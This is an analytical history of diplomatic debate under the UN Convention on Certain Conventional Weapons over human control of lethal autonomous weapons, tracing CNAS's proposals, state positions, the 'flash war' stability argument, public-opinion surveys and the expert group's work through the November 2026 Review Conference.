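Horowitz and Scharre left open the level at which someone must exercise control. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier decides whether to fire. All of these decisions are meaningful, and the soldier may have a fraction of a second to make the last one. People might also exercise control years earlier, when they design the weapon.

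Article 36 had already called for control over each individual attack, while accepting that one attack might include several target objects. It argued that control would cease to be meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed timely thought about the target, the context and the effects. In its closing statement, ICRAC also called for control "over all individual attacks".

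In Geneva, the United States and Israel took a much wider view of where human judgment enters. The American delegation said that development, acquisition and use all need human judgment, and Israel listed stages from research and programming to the decision to employ the weapon. If all of these stages count, a great deal of human judgment could go into a weapon before its launch and none into the particular attack.

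Whether the crew of a supervised air defence system is in control depends on which human decision is required. If the decision to switch the system on is enough, the crew is in control. If each attack needs its own decision, the answer also depends on whether a salvo of incoming missiles counts as one attack or many. An account of human control that leaves these questions open cannot settle the cases on which states were most likely to disagree.

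### The statements of 15 and 17 April

CNAS presented the components in a floor statement on Wednesday 15 April, during the second session on the characteristics of LAWS. In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Meaningful Human Control* (2015), the project said that it "did not originate this concept" and offered the components as a description of how people control weapons today. It declined to say whether the concept was useful or whether the CCW should adopt it.

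The statement describes this as an account of control over "weapons that are not autonomous". That does not quite fit the March paper, which included supervised air defences, a kind of autonomous weapon under CNAS's own definitions.

Article 36 spoke later in the same session. According to Wareham's summary, it described meaningful human control as a way to structure the debate and a guide to prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, and said that the idea "does not provide a framework for developing them". This may have been a reply to CNAS, whose components of meaningful human control developers could easily use as a checklist, but Wareham does not say so. The United States, which also spoke, thought "meaningful human control" was ambiguous or could be read too narrowly, and preferred to talk about human judgment.

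On the last day, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) reported that no state had denied the need for some human control over the use of force. It said there "seems to be an emerging consensus that human control and judgment is needed", whether one calls the control meaningful, adequate or effective.

Wareham's record partly supports this. In the opening debate, 18 of the 32 states that spoke expressed interest in meaningful human control, and many suggested making it a central part of the talks. Poland called it a useful framework, and Ireland called it "critical". On the final day the Red Cross committee, like CNAS, saw broad agreement on keeping human control over the critical functions of weapons.

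But several governments had considerable doubts. France found the notion "too vague". India, which had been sceptical in 2014, said that its "doubts have deepened". Pakistan, which wanted a ban, was "equally confused", so the scepticism was not limited to governments that hoped to keep their options open. Switzerland thought that words like "meaningful" and "appropriate" had "no meaning by themselves". Russia, which opposed "losing control" over such weapons, said on the final day that the only common element it had found was that everyone must obey IHL.

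China had warned on 14 April against assuming that states which had not spoken favoured meaningful human control. CNAS's claim was broader because it did not depend on that phrase, but it rested partly on the absence of objections. There was a consensus that people should have some role, but states had not agreed on what that role was. The March paper had tried to define it, but no state in Wareham's account took up the paper's three components as a set.

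### From "meaningful" to "appropriate", and after

The split over wording continued in April 2016. The Netherlands said it would not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, though it also rejected a moratorium. The United States repeated its preference for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The recommendations that states agreed on that Friday use the phrase "appropriate human involvement". The chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, called this a "rapprochement" between the two phrases, and Wareham called it awkward.

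Every part of the compromise phrase could have come from a source other than CNAS. "Appropriate" is the Pentagon's adjective. In a May 2014 memorandum for delegates, which Horowitz and Scharre quote, Article 36 listed both "appropriate" and "human involvement" among terms for the same or a similar idea. Israel spoke in April 2015 of "the appropriate degree of human involvement". CNAS's advice not to dwell on the adjective may have made a compromise easier, but Article 36 had implied the same advice in its memorandum a year earlier.

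Later drafts continued to combine the two vocabularies. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treats "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" as another name for meaningful human control. In November 2025, *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a joint paper by a group of states, noted "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase used in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) the following month. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepts either wording, but asks for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control.

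The question of whether human control is a new rule also came back. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* of January 2026, the chair moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS, which made it look more like a new rule. Türkiye disputed that reading on 4 September 2026, the final day of the group's talks. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, its delegate said that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standards beyond IHL and do not require constant direct control.

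By then the word "human" had changed position in the text. United Nations transcripts show that Greece accepted "control and human judgment" in place of the earlier wording, saying the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to modify both "control" and "judgment."

The draft paragraph behind this phrase was far more specific than anything states had said in 2015. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its elements:

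- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use of the weapon is lawful and ethical;
- limits on targets, time, area, scale and the number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The chain-of-command element resembles CNAS's demand for enough information to judge lawfulness. The other elements have equally good or better precedents elsewhere. UNIDIR had discussed limits on time and area in 2014, and ICRAC had asked that year for a means to abort an attack. Horowitz and Scharre thought such a means unrealistic as a general rule, and their paper has no counterpart to the rule about changing the weapon's targets. CNAS may have helped to make human control a matter of training, testing and information as well as principle, but the same ideas were in the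 Pentagon's directive and in UNIDIR's work.

The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that American and Russian diplomats had shortly before removed language requiring the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. Yu was relaying an account based on anonymous sources, but Austria also complained publicly of late deletions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Predictability matters to CNAS's standard too, because operators who cannot recall a weapon can have effective control over it only if they know how it will behave.

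In November 2026 the Review Conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", and that states left open whether the instrument would be binding.

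## Strategic stability and the move to a formal expert group, 2015–2017

The debate about human control mostly concerned how people fight once a war has begun. CNAS also wanted delegates to consider whether autonomous weapons could start a war or make one worse. In his talk of 13 April 2015, Scharre said that many discussions had looked mainly at the humanitarian side, although the weapons also raised "potentially serious questions about crisis stability". According to CNAS's text, he told the meeting that "some things are legal and moral, but unwise"; a lawful weapon could still start or worsen a war.

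### The flash-war argument

Scharre saw three reasons why armed forces might want weapons that choose their own targets: they react faster than people, they can keep fighting when an enemy jams communications, and a government may fear that its rivals will build them first. Each could also make a crisis harder to manage. Speed leaves people less time to reconsider, a commander without a radio link cannot call a weapon back, and a government afraid of falling behind may cut its testing short.

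Scharre's main example was the American stock market's fall on 6 May 2010, when it lost nearly 10% of its value in a few minutes. An automated sale had interacted with high-frequency trading programs too fast for people to step in. Scharre thought opposing autonomous weapons might interact in a similar way and produce what he called a "flash war".

Suppose two rivals have unmanned ships patrolling the same waters, both programmed to return fire. One ship misreads a signal and shoots. The other side's ships fire back, and the first side's ships respond in turn. Both navies may lose ships before any officer understands what is happening, even though nearly every machine worked as designed and neither government chose to fight.

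Neither side could rule this out by testing, because the result depends on both sides' programs and countries are unlikely to share their algorithms. Scharre added that hacking, false data, human error and malfunctions could make the problem worse. In their primer for delegates, Scharre and colleagues suggested that the effect on a crisis could be greatest where states fear an enemy will try to keep them from knowing what is happening.

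Scharre proposed that states discuss "rules of the road" for autonomy in weapons, but did not say what the rules would be. The primer is slightly more specific. It notes that the 2010 stock market crash led to new "circuit breakers", and suggests "human circuit breakers" as a fail-safe for weapons.

The comparison with the stock market is more useful for understanding the danger than for finding remedies. An exchange can halt all trading at once and cancel some trades afterwards, but nobody has that authority over two hostile navies. If one navy's weapons pause for human approval and the other's do not, the cautious side may lose its ships. Each navy would therefore want proof that the other had installed the same safeguard, which is hard to give without revealing software. The crash also does not show that a clash between machines would grow into a war, because governments would still have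 to decide whether to keep fighting and might treat the first shots as an accident.

In February 2016 Scharre discussed the risk of accidents at greater length in a CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He argued that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition or someone regained control, whereas requiring a person to approve each attack limits the harm.

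CNAS said in its primer that some autonomous weapons, such as automated air and missile defences, could make war less likely by reducing the incentive to attack. This is plausible for a base that expects rocket fire. But Cold War strategists also worried that a state with good defences might feel safe enough to strike first, and that its rival, fearing this, might act sooner.

Scharre told delegates that weapons under the sea, in space or in cyberspace "could be quite troubling" for stability. That concern also conflicts with CNAS's suggestion the next day to use LAWS only where there are no civilians, such as under the sea. Several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines, so an autonomous vehicle that hunts submarines might endanger few civilians and still alarm a nuclear power. CNAS did not say whether stability or the safety of civilians should come first. The primer recommended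 that states examine stability more closely after the April meeting, "perhaps in the form of a working group".

### Horowitz's survey

The 2015 programme already included a session on "general security issues" on the afternoon of 16 April, with Horowitz as one of three speakers. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2015) mentioned security in its subtitle, but every later slide was about public opinion.

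Horowitz addressed the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war dating from 1899. It protects people under the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" even where no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch had used the clause in its case for a ban, and earlier surveys had found that the public disliked autonomous weapons. Horowitz replied that the survey answers depended partly on the questions. He thought that only clear evidence of overwhelming opposition could show that the weapons violated the public conscience.

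He had asked two questions of 1,000 Americans in October 2014 and of 300 Indians in April 2015. Only the American sample was nationally representative.

| Question | Country | Favour autonomous weapons | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you rather send autonomous weapons or soldiers on a military intervention? | United States | 34% | 37% | 29% (prefer soldiers) |
| The same | India | 48% | 16% | 36% (prefer soldiers) |
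| Should your country develop and use LAWS to protect its ships, planes and bases? | United States | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| The same | India | 80% | 11% | 9% |

These figures are good evidence that people will accept autonomous weapons for some purposes, but much weaker evidence of their views on the weapons in dispute. The question about ships and bases describes a job that supervised defences such as Aegis already do. In the other question, the alternative to using autonomous weapons is to put the respondent's own soldiers at risk. Respondents could not choose a remotely piloted drone or no intervention. None of the slides reports a plain question about whether people approve of autonomous weapons.

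Peter Asaro made a similar criticism for ICRAC during the discussion, saying that Horowitz had confused people's wish to protect troops with their opinion of the weapons (Asaro 2015, *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*). The Open Roboethics Initiative, which had presented its own survey at a side event that Tuesday, had offered respondents more alternatives, including drones, and asked for their reasons. The main reason people gave for rejecting the weapons was that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. Asaro agreed with Horowitz that public opinion and public conscience differ, but concluded that a survey must connect opinions to moral values before it can be evidence of public conscience.

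According to Wareham, Sierra Leone also responded to the survey and Russia supported the earlier comments on it, though Wareham's summary gives no details of either remark. Russia's interest is understandable, because that morning it had called the Martens Clause an integral part of customary law and a significant barrier in this field.

Horowitz published another survey in the journal *Research & Politics* in early 2016. This one included a neutral question, on which 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them, and 15% were unsure. Other respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops, that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. The respondents were a convenience sample, so the percentages may not match those for Americans in general.

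Charli Carpenter, the political scientist whose 2013 survey Horowitz was building on, objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). The scenarios presented the weapons' possible advantages, Carpenter wrote, but left out dangers such as civilian deaths or machines running out of control. Carpenter argued that the scenarios therefore measured when people would set their moral concerns aside, and that the neutral question confirmed that opponents outnumbered supporters.

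Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed such weapons, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. The design was reasonable for that purpose, but delegates in April 2015 saw only the favourable scenarios, without the neutral result for comparison. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that in a later Ipsos poll of 26 countries, commissioned by the Campaign, 61% of respondents opposed the weapons and 22% supported them.

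### Other sources of the stability theme

Several governments raised security concerns without any evident help from CNAS. In the opening debate on 13 April 2015, before Scharre's talk, China said the weapons could upset the strategic balance and affect arms control. Britain asked the next day whether they might encourage arms races. On 16 April, Pakistan said the weapons would make states more willing to go to war.

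ICRAC came closest to Scharre's argument. On 15 April it warned of wars arising from arms races, software errors or "the unexpected interactions of complex systems", and said people might be unable to stop high-speed attacks by machines. It had also brought to the meeting a leaflet on ten problems for global security. In a statement on 16 April, Asaro added that autonomous weapons would increase the risk of pre-emptive attacks, including nuclear ones.

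China feared that developing countries without the weapons would become their victims, and Pakistan spoke of asymmetric warfare. These concerns differed from the fear of a flash war, because a rule that prevented accidents between two well-armed rivals would do little for a country that had no such weapons. India's concern in April 2016 was closer to Scharre's. India saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if both sides in an evenly matched conflict used LAWS.

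The 2016 meeting had two sessions on security, up from one the year before, and none of their eight speakers came from CNAS. In the first, on 14 April, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia spoke about arms races and operational risks such as jamming, hacking and design failures. Eneken Tikk-Ringas of Estonia said that advanced capabilities are an important part of deterrence. The next morning John Borrie discussed "unintentional risks and system accidents", the subject of Scharre's February report.

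Few governments joined the discussions. Wareham lists two states in the discussion after the first session and three after the second, compared with 22 in a session on legal reviews of weapons. Pakistan did make a formal statement, but used it to ask whether the CCW was giving security enough attention and whether the UN General Assembly or the Conference on Disarmament might help. Delegations to talks under a treaty about humanitarian limits on weapons may have had more to say about law.

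Security nevertheless took up much of the list of topics that the meeting recommended for a GGE. Wareham gives seven, and five of them concern security:

- regional and global security and stability;
- the threshold for armed conflict;
- the risk of an arms race;
- proliferation, including to non-state groups;
- risks from cyber operations.

The other two items on the list are compliance with IHL and ethical questions. CNAS had called for more attention to stability, and the list gave it more. But China, Pakistan and the campaigners were at least as concerned as CNAS about arms races and proliferation, and no item refers to fast, accidental interactions between weapons. When the chair introduced his first draft on 12 April, he said its contents came from the previous year's discussions and those of the day before. States did not agree on a text until the fourth draft, so the security topics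 could have entered at several points.

### From informal talks to a GGE

Human Rights Watch (2015) told the April 2015 meeting that a GGE would show that the CCW "is not just a discussion forum". At least a dozen states supported a GGE that week, including Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Pakistan. France and Britain preferred to continue as before, India was cautious, and the United States said it was flexible.

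In November 2015, states chose a third informal meeting instead, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing burning and killer robots*. But the new mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus. Earlier meetings had produced only a chair's report.

In the opening debate in April 2016, most of the states that spoke supported a GGE and none opposed it. The American delegate, Meier (2016), was less specific, and in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* looked forward to further discussion and to recommendations for "possible future work". At the end of the week, states agreed that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a GGE. Russia accepted this but called more formal talks premature, because states still did not agree on what they were discussing.

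CNAS still asked for less than the Campaign. Apart from the working group on stability, it had sought only further discussion, and its closing statement in April 2015 said there was still work to do on a common understanding. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) praised states for continuing the talks and said there was "much work to be done" on human control, but did not mention a GGE. CNAS's position was therefore closer to the United States' than to the Campaign's, though it did not argue against a GGE.

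The 2016 statement does not mention strategic stability either. Scharre and Sayler had mentioned it in a press note on the first day of the meeting, but CNAS's statement discussed the human role. Its closest point to the flash-war argument was that people must limit autonomy so that failures do not have "catastrophic consequences".

However, CNAS had moved slightly closer to its critics on human control. It now said that people needed "sufficient time" as well as sufficient information to decide that an attack was lawful, and that they had to be able to judge when an attack should stop. The March 2015 paper had set neither condition. CNAS added that people did not have to supervise every weapon in real time, and gave the cruise missile as an example of a weapon that nobody supervises this way. It is unclear what the ability to stop an attack would then require after launch.

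The Review Conference met from 12 to 16 December 2016. On the opening day, Human Rights Watch (2016) called a GGE "the only credible outcome" and asked for three to four weeks of meetings in 2017, with a mandate that would lead to negotiations. States agreed to set up the group, and Firstpost's *UN agrees to discuss regulations on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) puts their number at 89. But they planned only two weeks of work and gave the group a mandate to explore and agree on possible recommendations. The April list was to guide the discussion, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*.

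The UN then cancelled the group's first session, due in August 2017, because some states had not paid their contributions. This halved the group's meeting time.

### The first meeting and Scharre's remarks

The GGE finally met from 13 to 17 November 2017. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* describes discussions of technology, military matters, law and ethics. States agreed in their report that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. Neither point was new, but states had now adopted both in a formal document rather than a chair's personal summary.

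*Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), delivered on 15 November, described how quickly the technology was changing. When states last met, in April 2016, the company DeepMind had recently shown AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from 30 million human moves and beat the best human player. By October 2017, a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had taught itself without any human games. After three days of practice, it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none.

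Scharre concluded that states should not base their decisions on what machines could do at the time. He warned that giving up a technology might mean losing uses of automation that made war more humane, but he also warned against a "headlong rush" into autonomy. He asked delegates to imagine having every technology they could want and to say which decisions people should still make, and why. CNAS had asked them almost the same question in April 2016.

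This is a good reply to anyone who wants a ban only because machines cannot yet tell soldiers from civilians, but it does not answer those who think a machine should never make the decision, however capable it becomes. Scharre's question allows for that view, though he did not take a side. He said that the choice between "meaningful", "appropriate" and "necessary" mattered less than working out the legal, moral, operational and strategic reasons for human involvement. His remarks alluded to the flash-war argument only through the word "strategic", although stability was now one of the group's recommended topics.

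### The group after the 2026 Review Conference

Nine years later the GGE is still at work. Halfway through the Review Conference of November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 parties but decides by consensus, so this majority could not start negotiations. Russia had blocked the agenda on the Monday, Løvold reports, and the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument.

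The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the GGE will continue drafting until 2028. The conference left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.
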